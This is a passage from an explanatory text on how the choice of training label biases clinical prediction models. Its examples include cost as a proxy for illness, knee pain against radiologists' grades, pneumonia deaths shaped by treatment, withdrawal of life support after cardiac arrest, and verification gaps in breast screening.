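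$$E[H \mid R, \text{Black}] = E[H \mid R, \text{White}]$$

where $R$ is the score and $H$ is the patient's illness in the year the score was meant to predict. The two sides were far apart. At the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Blood tests and blood pressure readings agreed: at the same score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

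The equation roughly holds if $H$ is cost instead of illness. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, Black patients averaged $35,541 in costs and White patients $34,059. A developer who checked the model's calibration by race using cost, the model's own label, would have found almost nothing wrong.

This is because hospitals and insurers spend less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. With the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year. Everyone in the study had insurance, so a lack of cover can't explain the gap. Obermeyer and colleagues point to practical barriers such as transport and time off work, and to discrimination and mistrust between patients and doctors. Black patients also had less surgery and fewer specialist visits, but more emergency care and dialysis.

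Suppose two people each have four chronic conditions. One sees specialists regularly and will cost $9,000 next year. The other can't easily get time off work, misses appointments and will cost $7,200. If the programme takes everyone with a predicted cost above $8,000, a perfect cost model selects only the first person. A more accurate model would not help the second person, because the cost predictions are already right.

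### Changing the label

To find out how much the label mattered, the researchers trained three new models on the hospital's data that differed only in their label. All three left out race. The table describes the 3% of patients with the highest scores under each model. "Avoidable" costs are those from emergency visits and hospital stays.

| Label used in training | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
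|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Switching the label from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those selected and barely weakened the programme's financial case. Care management works mainly by preventing the crises that put people in hospital, and the patients selected by chronic conditions accounted for almost as much avoidable cost as those selected by total cost.

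The paper's abstract gives a larger figure, an increase from 17.7% to 46.5%. It comes from a separate simulation that replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the threshold were equally ill. The simulation used each patient's actual illnesses, which a model would have had to predict, so the retrained models are a better guide to what a hospital could achieve.

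Doctors could have corrected the model, since they had a say in who joined the programme. The patients who enrolled were 19.2% Black, compared with an expected 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores. Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that doctors corrected a small part of the bias, but by their statistical test the difference could easily be due to chance. Enrolling the patients with the worst predicted health would have produced a group that was 29.2% Black. A doctor reviewing one patient at a time probably could not see a pattern that appears only across thousands of patients.

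When the researchers contacted the developer, it repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients and confirmed the result. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients. The researchers and the developer then tried a label that combined health with cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. They also began an unpaid collaboration on a better measure of health for a future version.

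The response was constructive, and the first repair required only a new label. But the 84% refers only to the gap in illness at equal scores. The study didn't measure what happened to patients whom the original model had passed over, or whether those selected under a new label would benefit. Health systems choose the sickest patients on the assumption that they gain the most from a care programme, as Obermeyer and colleagues acknowledge.

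### Patients' pain in place of radiologists' grades

A clinician's judgement can also be the wrong label. Radiologists grade osteoarthritis of the knee from X-rays, usually on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, which researchers developed decades ago in white British populations. Black patients report more pain than other patients with the same grade. Stanford HAI, Stanford University's AI institute, says this raised the question of whether the extra pain comes from the knee or from something outside it, such as stress. Surgery and physiotherapy can help with pain from the knee, but stress calls for other treatment.

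In 2021, a team from Stanford, Harvard, the University of Chicago and Berkeley tried to answer this by training a neural network on knee X-rays from 2,877 people. As the label, they used each patient's own pain score from a questionnaire instead of the usual radiologist's grade. They tested the network on another 1,295 people, among whom Black patients' pain scores were 10.6 points worse on average. Adjusting for the radiologists' grades reduced this gap to 9.7 points, while adjusting for the network's predictions reduced it to 6.1. The grades therefore accounted for 9% of the racial gap in pain, and the network's predictions for 43%.

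So a model could match radiologists' grades perfectly and still miss signs of pain in the X-ray. This matters because patients with higher grades are more likely to get a knee replacement. The team imagined a rule that offered surgery only for knees with both severe pain and severe arthritis. Under this rule, 11% of Black patients' knees would qualify if the radiologists' grades defined severity. The figure would be 22% if the network's score defined it instead, with the same total number of knees counted as severe. The team had no data on how surgeons decide, and couldn't test whether the additional patients would benefit from an operation.

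The network was given only the X-ray, so it can learn only the part of reported pain that goes along with something visible in the image. This is a reply to the objection that pain is subjective. Two people with the same damage may answer a questionnaire differently, and it isn't clear why their answers should count for more than a trained radiologist's reading. Stress can change what a patient reports, but if it leaves no trace in the image, the network can't learn to predict its effect, which is noise in the label.

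This reply would fail if X-rays contained clues to a patient's race, because the network could then predict more pain for Black patients without detecting any damage. The team found that the network also predicted pain better than the grades did within racial groups, so it had learned more than race. More persuasive evidence comes from another experiment, in which they retrained the network without any Black patients, so it could not learn a link between being Black and pain. It still accounted for 2.3 times as much of the racial gap as the grades did. With diverse training sets of the same size, the figure averaged 4.9. The team attributes the difference to the diversity of the data, though some use of racial clues could also have contributed.

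The evidence supports the conclusion that the standard grade leaves out something real about the knee and that the omission affects Black patients more. It doesn't justify Stanford HAI's presentation of the result as a definitive answer. More than half of the gap remained unexplained, the network's predictions accounted for only 16% of the variation in pain between patients (compared with 10% for the grades), and the team couldn't say which features of the knee the network used.

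### A procedure for choosing a label

Both studies suggest steps that a developer could take before training a model, and that a hospital could ask about before buying one.

1. Name the decision. "Who would benefit from a nurse's help?" is a different question from "Who will be expensive?" As Chen and colleagues note, some organisations really do want to predict spending, and for them cost is a reasonable label.
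2. List the candidate labels. For a care programme, these include total cost, avoidable cost and the number of active conditions. For a knee, they include the radiologist's grade and the patient's pain.
3. Ask who is under-recorded by each label. Costs understate the needs of people who get less care, diagnoses miss people who rarely see a doctor, and a grading scale can miss damage that its authors never studied.
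4. Train a model on each label, then compare the models on an outcome that none of them was trained on.

The last step matters because comparing the retrained models on their own labels can't show which one to use. In the table, each model did better than the others on the label it was trained on. Blood sugar control or blood pressure would be a fairer test for the care programme. For knees, researchers could measure how much patients improve after surgery.

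The third step is easier to see with numbers. Suppose doctors diagnose a share $r_g$ of the people in group $g$ who have diabetes, and never diagnose anyone who doesn't have it. Then

$$\text{share labelled diabetic} = \text{share with diabetes} \times r_g$$

If 20% of people in each of two groups have diabetes, and doctors have diagnosed 80% of the cases in one group and 60% in the other, a model that perfectly fits labels based on those diagnoses will predict average risks of 16% and 12%. If doctors offer a blood test when the predicted risk is at least 15%, a typical member of the first group would get the test and a typical member of the second wouldn't, although both are equally likely to have diabetes.

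*Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) describes this pattern in a model that predicts doctors' diabetes diagnoses from age, ethnicity and body mass index. The model underestimated risk for everyone, but especially for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients. An audit for unequal label error would estimate $r_g$ directly by giving a better test to a random sample from each group. The sample has to be random because blood tests in ordinary records, like diagnoses, come only from people who saw a doctor.

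Obermeyer and colleagues' count of chronic conditions has the same weakness, since it depends on diagnoses. If doctors had missed more conditions in Black patients than in White patients, the real difference in illness at equal scores would be larger than the measured difference.

Even a carefully chosen label can leave out part of what matters. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) discusses "omitted payoffs", things people care about that the predicted outcome doesn't capture. One example would be a patient's willingness to take part in a care programme.

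### Later audits of cost labels

Singh and Ramamurthy (2019), in *Understanding racial bias in health using the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey data*, trained care-management models on a nationally representative American survey, using health expenses as the label. Like the company's model, these models inherited racial bias, and simple corrections reduced it significantly.

Sometimes cost is the only label available. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) compares a simple and a complex model trained to predict future costs, using synthetic data that Obermeyer and colleagues released to imitate the hospital's records. The simple model found more patients with high medical needs, whatever the size of the programme, because the complex model tended to select patients with high expected spending. Adding inputs usually improves a model's predictions of its label,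 but this helps little if the label is wrong.

In a later guide, the *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, Obermeyer and other researchers argue that a model trained on a biased proxy will be biased whatever its inputs, and that race can be a useful input if the label is right (quoted in *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment*, 2021). The experiment with simple models weakens the first claim a little, because leaving out inputs reduced the damage. But removing race alone is not enough, since the original cost model was biased even though race was never an input.

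Explaining the model's outputs probably wouldn't have exposed the problem either. *Beyond Model Interpretability* (2024) argues that an explanation of the cost model would have shown that cost was important, but not that unequal access to care made cost misleading.

### US non-discrimination rules

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. In 2024, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued a rule with a provision on "patient care decision support tools" (Federal Register, 2024). According to the law firm McDermott's guide, *Section 1557 patient care decision support tools*, the definition covers tools that determine eligibility for care, so a care-management score seems to qualify.

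The provision bans discrimination through such tools. It also requires hospitals and other covered organisations to make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure race, sex, age or another protected trait, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from using them. HHS said in a letter that the rule doesn't prescribe particular steps.

The duty to identify tools therefore depends on a model's inputs, not its label. A cost model that used none of those traits would fall outside this duty, though the general ban would still apply. The model that Obermeyer and colleagues studied used age and sex, so a hospital would have had to look at it, but a review focused on those two inputs could easily have missed a racial gap caused by the label. DLA Piper (2024), another law firm, noted that the rule doesn't directly address implicit bias.

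The provision on decision tools was still in force in December 2026. A federal court struck down other parts of the 2024 rule, concerning gender identity, in October 2025. An HHS notice in the Federal Register (2026) lists those parts and does not include the provision.

A different change may matter more for proxy labels. In July 2026, HHS ended "disparate-impact" liability in its regulations under Title VI, an older civil rights law, so it no longer treats a policy as a violation merely because it harms one racial group more than another. HHS argues that the old approach encouraged organisations to balance their numbers by race, and says it will still consider statistical disparities as evidence of intentional discrimination. The National Health Law Program, responding to a parallel rule in *NHeLP Denounces Department of Justice Final Rule Rescinding Historic Anti-Discrimination Protections*,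 warns that discriminatory effects will become harder to identify and remedy.

The cost model's bias was an effect of this kind, which apparently nobody intended. LeadingAge (2026), an association of care providers for older people, points out that the HHS change applies only to Title VI. But Section 1557 defines race discrimination by reference to Title VI, so it is now less certain that the ban on discriminatory tools covers a badly chosen label. (Who is liable for the resulting harm is a separate question.)

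Hospitals will also have less information about the models they buy. Since January 2025, certified health record software has had to give users 31 facts about each predictive tool it supplies, including what data the tool learned from and how the developer validated it. ONC, the federal office for health information technology, removes this requirement from 28 December 2026 in a deregulatory rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026). According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), the office said that clinicians rarely opened the information during care. Nonalgorithmic reasonably replies that the main readers were the hospital committees that buy and oversee these tools. Once the requirement ends, a committee that wants to know which label a vendor used will have to ask for it in the contract.

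## Pneumonia and cardiac arrest, where treatment changes the outcome

Costs and X-ray grades are poor labels when they measure something other than what patients need. Death is a label that hospitals record reliably and doctors rarely dispute, but whether a patient dies depends partly on treatment. A model trained on deaths predicts how patients fare under the care that hospitals were already giving, and its predictions can fail once a hospital uses them to change that care.

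### Asthma and deaths from pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, a large American project tested whether machine learning could predict which patients with pneumonia would die. Hospitals would admit the high-risk patients and treat the low-risk ones at home, which is cheaper and often safer, since people can catch other infections in hospital. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks gave the best predictions, with an AUROC on one dataset of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression. A less accurate method, which produced written rules, generated the strange rule that patients with asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia than other patients.

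The pattern was real. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma tend to seek care sooner. The model had learned

$$P(\text{death} \mid \text{patient's characteristics, usual care})$$

but a doctor deciding whether to send someone home needs to know

$$P(\text{death} \mid \text{patient's characteristics, treatment at home})$$

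For many patients, the risk of death under usual care may be close to the risk if they were treated at home. The two risks were far apart for asthmatic patients, but the size of the gap couldn't be estimated from the records because hospitals had rarely treated such patients at home.

Suppose, using invented figures, that 5% of asthmatic patients with pneumonia die when given intensive care and 20% would die if sent home with antibiotics. A model trained on patients who received intensive care predicts a 5% risk, so a hospital that sends home everyone with a predicted risk below 6% would send these patients home. Among 1,000 of them, deaths would rise from 50 to 200. Yet every label in the training data was correct, and external validation at other hospitals that also give asthmatic patients intensive care would have confirmed the 5%.

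Whether the model is right therefore depends on its use. Caruana (2022) points out that the unrepaired model would suit a health insurer, which wants to know what will happen to patients under usual care.

The researchers knew how to fix the asthma problem in the neural networks, for example by leaving asthmatic patients out of the training data. They rejected the networks because they couldn't tell what else needed fixing. If hospitals also treated pregnant women with pneumonia more aggressively, the networks might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk without anyone knowing. The researchers used logistic regression instead. It had also learned that asthma lowers the risk, but anyone could find the weight on asthma and change it.

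### A model that doctors can read and edit

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets with a more flexible interpretable model, meaning one whose whole calculation a person can read and check. The data covered 14,199 patients, 1,542 of whom had died, with 46 facts about each. The model is a generalised additive model with pairwise terms, or GA2M:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i<j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

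Here $p$ is the predicted probability of death and $\beta_0$ sets the baseline. Each $x_j$ is an input such as age, and the curve $f_j$ gives the amount that input adds to the log-odds on the left. Each $f_j$ can bend to fit the data, whereas in logistic regression it is a straight line. The last sum covers pairs of inputs that matter in combination. The software fits the single curves first, then looks for pairs that reduce the remaining error. It kept 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs.

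To read a curve, a doctor finds the patient's value on the horizontal axis and reads the contribution on the vertical one. With a baseline risk of 10%, $\beta_0$ is about −2.2. The age curve contributes −0.27 below the age of 50, nothing at 70 and +0.35 at 86. Someone who is average in every other respect therefore has a predicted risk of about 8% at 45 and 14% at 86. A fever above 41.5°C adds at least 1 to the total, which raises the 86-year-old's predicted risk to 30% or more. Pairs of variables appear as heat maps, and the one for age and cancer shows that cancer adds the most risk in the youngest patients.

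The asthma curve again showed a lower risk. Doctors can easily edit it, either by deleting it so that asthma makes no difference or by redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. Each curve averages zero across the training patients, so deleting one doesn't shift the model's predictions up or down overall. But deleting the asthma curve would probably still leave asthmatic patients with too low a predicted risk, and the data can't show how high a redrawn curve should go, so that has to come from medical knowledge.

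The curves also revealed problems that the 1990s project had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both appeared to protect patients, probably because these patients also got earlier and more aggressive care. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the abstract of a talk by Caruana, adds heart disease as another example. It suggests that the old neural networks had learned these patterns too, but nobody noticed because the rule-based method had found only the asthma rule. A readable model trained alongside an opaque one can therefore miss some of the opaque model's problems.

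Other oddities came from how hospitals had recorded the data. The heart rate curve was flat between 40 and 120 beats a minute because the data showed no patients in that range. Every normal or unmeasured heart rate, 91% of the total, had been entered as zero. Patients with no result for a common kidney test had a lower risk, presumably because doctors don't order the test for people who look well.

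The table compares the AUROC of the GA2M and other methods on the pneumonia data and on a second task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. Random forests and LogitBoost both combine too many decision trees for a person to realistically read.

| Method | Pneumonia deaths | Return to hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Random forests | 0.846 | 0.767 |
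| LogitBoost | 0.849 | 0.784 |
| Additive model without pairs | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| GA2M | 0.858 | 0.783 |

The table omits the old neural network, which had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on this pneumonia dataset and so would be roughly level with the GA2M. Making the model readable therefore sacrificed almost no accuracy on either task. However, a model scores better on the pneumonia data if it ranks asthmatic patients as low-risk, because those patients did survive under usual care. Correcting the asthma curve would make the model safer but would probably lower its score.

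The second task also shows the limits of readability. Its model had nearly 4,000 inputs and more than 4,000 terms, and no doctor will check them all. Caruana and colleagues sort the terms for each patient by how much they add to the risk. For one patient with a 93% predicted chance of returning to the hospital, the top terms reflected 40 past hospital stays, 19 of them in the previous year. This sorting helps a doctor judge one prediction, but an error like the asthma one could easily remain among the thousands of curves.

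### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues more broadly that developers should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of opaque ones with explanations added afterwards. She says such an explanation can't match the opaque model everywhere, because if it did, it could replace the model.

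Rudin mainly disputes the belief that readable models must be less accurate. When the inputs are meaningful columns of data, such as age or blood pressure, she finds that simple and complex methods usually perform about equally well once developers have prepared the data properly. Reading a model can also improve accuracy, because it exposes faults in the data, such as the missing heart rates in the pneumonia data. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%, but interpreting the results and reprocessing the data improved it significantly.

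Rudin also argues that people need to combine a risk score with facts the model doesn't have. Her example is a judge who doesn't realise that a proprietary score leaves out how serious the current crime is. Similarly, a doctor who knows that a pneumonia patient lives alone can adjust a readable score after seeing that this isn't one of its inputs. With an opaque score, the doctor can't tell whether another input already accounts for living alone.

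Good interpretable models take work to build. Rudin describes one approach, which looks for the model $f$ that minimises

$$\text{share of training cases that } f \text{ gets wrong} + \lambda \times \text{size}(f)$$

where size might be the number of rules. If $\lambda$ is 0.01, a further rule is worth adding only if it cuts the error by at least one percentage point. Finding the best such model is computationally hard, but her group's software did it in under a minute for data on criminal reoffending. The result had three rules and was about as accurate as a commercial tool with more than 130 inputs. Rudin thinks such effort is worthwhile when a flawed model could do serious harm. She also thinks companies have little reason to make it, since they can charge for a secret model and would struggle to charge for three rules.

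She therefore proposes banning opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions where an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker version would require anyone introducing an opaque model to report how well interpretable methods perform on the same task. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) makes a similar case and adds that most people who use machine learning never try to build an interpretable model.

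The weaker rule seems clearly worthwhile for models that use hospital records, because the burden is small and buyers would see what they gain from an opaque model. The stronger rule would require someone to decide what counts as "equally accurate". The project gave up 0.09 of AUROC on the first pneumonia dataset by choosing logistic regression over neural networks, and some patients might have been worse off as a result.

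### Images, correlated inputs and misread curves

Rudin has much less evidence for images and free text. She accepts that deep learning has a large advantage on images and that it is harder to say what "interpretable" means for them. But she argues that developers can make image models partly readable without losing accuracy, for instance by building models that compare a new case with earlier ones. This might expose a shortcut such as the chest drain, but a doctor still couldn't check the whole calculation the way they can with the pneumonia curves. Developers can turn text into ordinary columns of data, and the data on returns to hospital included summaries of doctors' notes. The final model is then readable, but its users also have to trust whatever produced the summaries.

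Correlated inputs make a model's curves harder to interpret, even in ordinary records. Two blood tests in the pneumonia data, urea nitrogen and creatinine, both reflect how well the kidneys work. If they rise and fall together, a model can assign most of the effect to either one and predict about equally well, so neither curve shows that test's own effect. Caruana and colleagues acknowledge that adding or removing an input and retraining the model would change the other curves. If developers tried to repair the model by deleting the asthma column and retraining, it might recover part of the same pattern from wheezing or chronic lung disease, where the pattern would be harder to recognise. It seems safer to keep asthma in during training and edit its curve afterwards.

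The most serious objection is that readers may overlook a pattern created by treatment if it matches what they expect. People noticed the asthma curve because it contradicted what doctors know. The age curve, for example, jumps at about 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that doctors may treat patients over 85 differently, though the jump could also be a quirk of the model. If these patients die more often partly because they get less treatment, a reader will probably attribute the whole increase to age. Caruana offers a useful rule of thumb that jumps at round numbers almost always come from human behaviour or policy, but it doesn't help with smooth curves.

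Caruana and colleagues don't claim that their curves show causes. They argue that opaque models contain the same patterns, and that a readable model at least lets people question them. This is a good reason to prefer readable models when they perform as well as opaque ones, but anyone reading the curves still needs to know how hospitals treated the patients in the data.

### Withdrawing life support after cardiac arrest

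An overly pessimistic prediction can go unnoticed if it leads to the patient's death. More than 150,000 Americans a year enter hospital after doctors or paramedics restart their hearts, and many are in a coma. Doctors try to judge who could wake up. If they see no chance, most families choose to withdraw life support, and the patient dies. The death then seems to confirm the prediction, although nobody can know whether the patient would otherwise have recovered. Such self-fulfilling predictions affect doctors as well as models. Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, point out that doctors take such deaths as evidence that their pessimism was justified.

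Decisions to withdraw care account for many of the deaths after cardiac arrest. In *Use of Prognostication Instruments in Prognostication Procedures of Postanoxic Coma Patients*, patients died from brain injury almost exclusively after doctors withdrew care. Doctors also limited treatment early for about a third of the patients whose outlook was still unclear.

Elmer and colleagues tried to estimate how many such patients might have recovered. Of 2,391 comatose patients at one American hospital, 620 regained consciousness and left hospital alive, and 340 had a known poor outcome. The other 1,431 died in ways that left their potential to recover unclear. Of these, 867 died after doctors withdrew life support because they expected severe brain damage. The other 564 died from organ failure or another cardiac arrest, and doctors might have held back some treatments. Three or four specialists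 from a panel of 38 reviewed each case and separately estimated the chance of recovery with continued treatment.

Every specialist put the chance below 1% in 36.2% of the cases, and every specialist put it at 1% or more in 15.9%. They disagreed in the remaining 47.9%, so at least one specialist put the chance at 1% or more in 63.8% of the cases. At least one put it at 10% or more in 14.2% of the cases, but all of them did so in only 18 cases.

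The timing of withdrawals is also concerning. Half of the withdrawals for expected brain damage happened within 76 hours of the arrest, while a quarter of the patients who woke up took more than 91 hours. The two groups differed in many ways, so this doesn't show that the patients whose treatment was withdrawn would have woken.

The specialists' estimates could be too high or too low. They knew that the patients had died, and they had built their expertise in hospitals where withdrawing life support hides mistaken prognoses. The researchers slipped in 30 patients who had recovered, and the specialists gave all of them a chance above 25%. That is reassuring, but the check covered only patients who did well. Elmer and colleagues also stress that withdrawing life support can be the right choice when recovery is possible, for example if the patient wouldn't have wanted to live with severe disability.

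### Ten ways to label the same patients

A developer who wants to predict recovery has to decide how to handle patients whose outcome is unknown. *Perils of Label Indeterminacy* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Elmer, 2025) uses the term label indeterminacy for cases like this, where some true labels are unknowable and developers have no principled way to choose between methods of filling them in. It differs from label noise because no amount of checking would reveal the right label.

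The researchers used data on 2,676 patients, 1,650 of whom had died after doctors withdrew life support. They trained ten models that differed only in how they handled those 1,650 patients. The table shows six of the models. AUROC was calculated only on patients with known outcomes. The last column gives the share of patients withdrawn from life support whose predicted chance of recovery was no more than 1%, a level that doctors often use in deciding whether to continue life support.

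| How the model handled withdrawn patients | AUROC | Predicted chance of 1% or less |
|---|---|---|
| Left them out | 0.925 | 30.1% |
| Assumed that none would have recovered | 0.925 | 52.0% |
| Copied the outcome of the most similar patient with a known one | 0.924 | 23.4% |
| Used all three experts' estimates | 0.927 | 6.7% |
| Used the most optimistic expert's estimate | 0.926 | 0.6% |
| Used experts only where all three said 1% or less | 0.924 | 43.9% |

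Each method has a flaw. Leaving the patients out biases the sample, because doctors withdraw life support from the patients who look worst. Assuming that none would have recovered treats every past decision as correct, which makes little sense if the aim is to improve those decisions. Copying a similar patient's outcome requires a similar patient whose treatment continued, and for some types of injury there isn't one.

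The models have almost identical AUROCs, so the usual test can't separate them. But for 323 (19.6%) of the withdrawn patients, at least one model predicted a chance of 1% or less and another predicted more than 10%. For one patient, the model based on the most optimistic expert gave a chance above 70%, while the one that copied similar patients gave less than 5%. For another patient, the same two models disagreed in the opposite direction. Recalibrating the models wouldn't fix these disagreements, because the models also rank patients differently.

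Some of the spread comes from how the team turned experts' ratings into numbers. A rating of "very small chance" covers 1% to 5%, and the team counted it as 5%, so one such rating among three raises the average above 1%. That can't explain the gap between 52.0% and 23.4%, though, because neither model used the experts' ratings.

Schoeffer and colleagues recommend that developers report how they constructed their labels and compare several labelling methods on the patients without known outcomes. They also suggest predicting something observable, such as how experts have judged similar cases. A model could abstain when its prediction depends heavily on the labelling method. For the 323 patients above, abstaining seems much safer than giving a family a single number.

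### Experts' guesses as a second test

In *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (August 2026) used the specialists' estimates to test models as well as to train them. Their data came from 1,068 patients with known outcomes and 1,429 without. They scored each model separately on the two groups, using the real outcome for the first and the specialists' average estimate for the second.

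They also built a neural network with an adjustable balance between the groups. Its loss function is

$$L = L_{\text{known}} + \lambda \, L_{\text{experts}}$$

where the first part measures errors on known outcomes and the second measures distance from the experts' estimates. A larger $\lambda$ pulls the predictions towards the experts. A separate setting gives extra weight to patients with known poor outcomes.

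In the table, the Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability of recovery and the outcome, which is 1 for recovery and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better. XGBoost is a widely used method based on decision trees.

| Model | AUROC, known outcomes | Brier score, known outcomes | Average gap from experts, other patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, known outcomes only | 0.882 | 0.116 | 41 points |
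| XGBoost with experts' average as label | 0.878 | 0.173 | 16 points |
| Neural network, moderate pull towards experts | 0.883 | 0.230 | 12 points |
| Neural network, strong pull towards experts | 0.884 | 0.407 | 5 points |

AUROC again doesn't show the differences. The first network gave patients without known outcomes a much higher chance of recovery than the experts did. That isn't surprising, since 68% of the patients in its training data had recovered, while the experts thought most of those without known outcomes had almost no chance.

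Shen and colleagues present the choice between these models as a trade-off for practitioners to settle. But predicting a 68% chance for every patient with a known outcome would give a Brier score of about 0.22, so the last two networks' probabilities are less accurate than a constant guess. The strongly adjusted network matches the experts partly by giving nearly everyone a low chance of recovery, including patients who recovered. Doctors who acted on those numbers could withdraw life support from people who would have woken up. XGBoost looks like a better compromise.

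The trade-off may also be less severe with better data. The models used only nine clinical variables from early in each patient's stay and no brain-wave recordings, so patients with very different prospects could have similar inputs. Agreement with the experts also doesn't prove accuracy, as Shen and colleagues acknowledge.

### Accurate predictions that harm patients

With life support, the harm is hard to see because the true outcome is missing. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) shows that a model can harm patients and still appear accurate even when every outcome is recorded.

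In one example, a hospital gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. Because the treatment has side effects, the hospital decides to reserve it for those with the best predicted chance of surviving six months. Patients with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner, so they lose the treatment. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital is now withholding it from the patients it helped most.

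Suppose there are 100 patients with each type of tumour, and radiotherapy helps only those with fast-growing ones.

| | Everyone treated | Model decides |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing tumour, alive at six months | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Fast-growing tumour, alive at six months | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| AUROC | 0.60 | 0.71 |

With only two groups, AUROC is the average of sensitivity and specificity. Here sensitivity is the share of survivors whom the model expected to do well, and specificity is the share of those who died whom it expected to do badly. The calculation is

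$$\text{before: } \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tfrac{60}{100} + \tfrac{60}{100}\right) = 0.60 \qquad \text{after: } \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tfrac{60}{80} + \tfrac{80}{120}\right) = 0.71$$

Twenty more people die, and the model's AUROC improves because the deaths are among patients for whom it predicted a poor outcome.

A model's AUROC can also fall because doctors used it to help patients. Suppose 30 of 100 high-risk patients and 10 of 100 low-risk patients would have a heart attack, and doctors use a model to identify the high-risk group and give them a drug that halves their risk. The drug prevents 15 heart attacks, but AUROC falls from 0.66 to 0.56 because the two groups' risks are now closer. A hospital that monitored only AUROC might switch off a model that was helping to prevent heart attacks.

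Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that this could help explain results such as the poor AUROC of Epic's first sepsis model. It probably explains little of that result, because an alert mostly leads to earlier treatment and doesn't prevent sepsis.

Calibration is more informative than AUROC here. In the radiotherapy example, the model predicted 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, but only 20% now survive. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is well calibrated before and after a hospital starts using it, it has changed no outcomes, because treatment either stayed the same or changed only for patients whose outcomes it didn't affect. So a useful model should lose some calibration. The loss alone doesn't show whether patients are better or worse off, since the heart drug would also cause a loss of calibration.

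The proofs cover a simple case, with two groups of patients and a hospital that previously treated either everyone or no one. Real hospitals are more complicated, but the mechanism doesn't depend on unusual numbers. In the simulations, harmful models could gain more than 0.1 in AUROC even when the treatment helped on average. Doctors do withhold treatment from some patients with a poor outlook. In small-cell lung cancer, for example, they use prognostic scores partly to avoid treating patients who seem unlikely to benefit.

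The asthma error would have been easier to catch after deployment, because asthmatic patients sent home would have died more often than the model predicted and its scores would have got worse. If an overly pessimistic prediction leads doctors to withhold a treatment that works, the patient's death counts as a correct prediction, which makes the error harder to catch.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues argue that American and European regulators' guidance on monitoring focuses too much on predictive performance. They recommend cluster randomised trials, in which researchers give the model to randomly chosen clinicians and compare their patients' outcomes with those of other clinicians' patients. Comparing outcomes before and after a hospital adopts a model is easier, but other changes in care can distort the result.

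Such a trial could also work for cardiac arrest. It would compare how many patients recover in each group, so researchers wouldn't need to know what would have happened to any particular patient. They would have to follow patients long enough to include those who wake late, and record how disabled the survivors are, because a hospital could raise its survival rate by never withdrawing life support.

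## Breast cancer screening checked by biopsy and follow-up

Researchers have tested AI more thoroughly in breast screening than in sepsis or cardiac arrest, including in a randomised trial of more than 100,000 women. The reference standard is also stronger, because a pathologist examines breast tissue if a mammogram (an X-ray of the breast) looks suspicious enough. The label then doesn't rest on a radiologist's opinion of the image, but only about one woman in a hundred has this biopsy.

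### Women who never have a biopsy

In most European programmes, two radiologists read each mammogram separately and settle doubtful cases by discussion or arbitration. If the suspicion persists, the programme recalls the woman for more imaging and perhaps a biopsy. In Germany, about 42 of every 1,000 women screened were recalled, 10 had a biopsy and 6 had cancer, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025).

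The other 990 count as healthy unless a cancer comes to light before their next screening. Doctors call these interval cancers. Some were visible on the earlier mammogram in hindsight, and others grew later. Programmes then calculate

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{\text{cancers found at screening}}{\text{cancers found at screening} + \text{interval cancers}}$$

This leaves two gaps, one of which is incomplete verification. If both radiologists overlook a slow-growing tumour and the next screening finds it, the woman is still recorded as healthy at the first screening. Some researchers wait longer before accepting a negative label. The Norwegian study *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)*, for example, counted women as free of cancer only after two more negative screening rounds.

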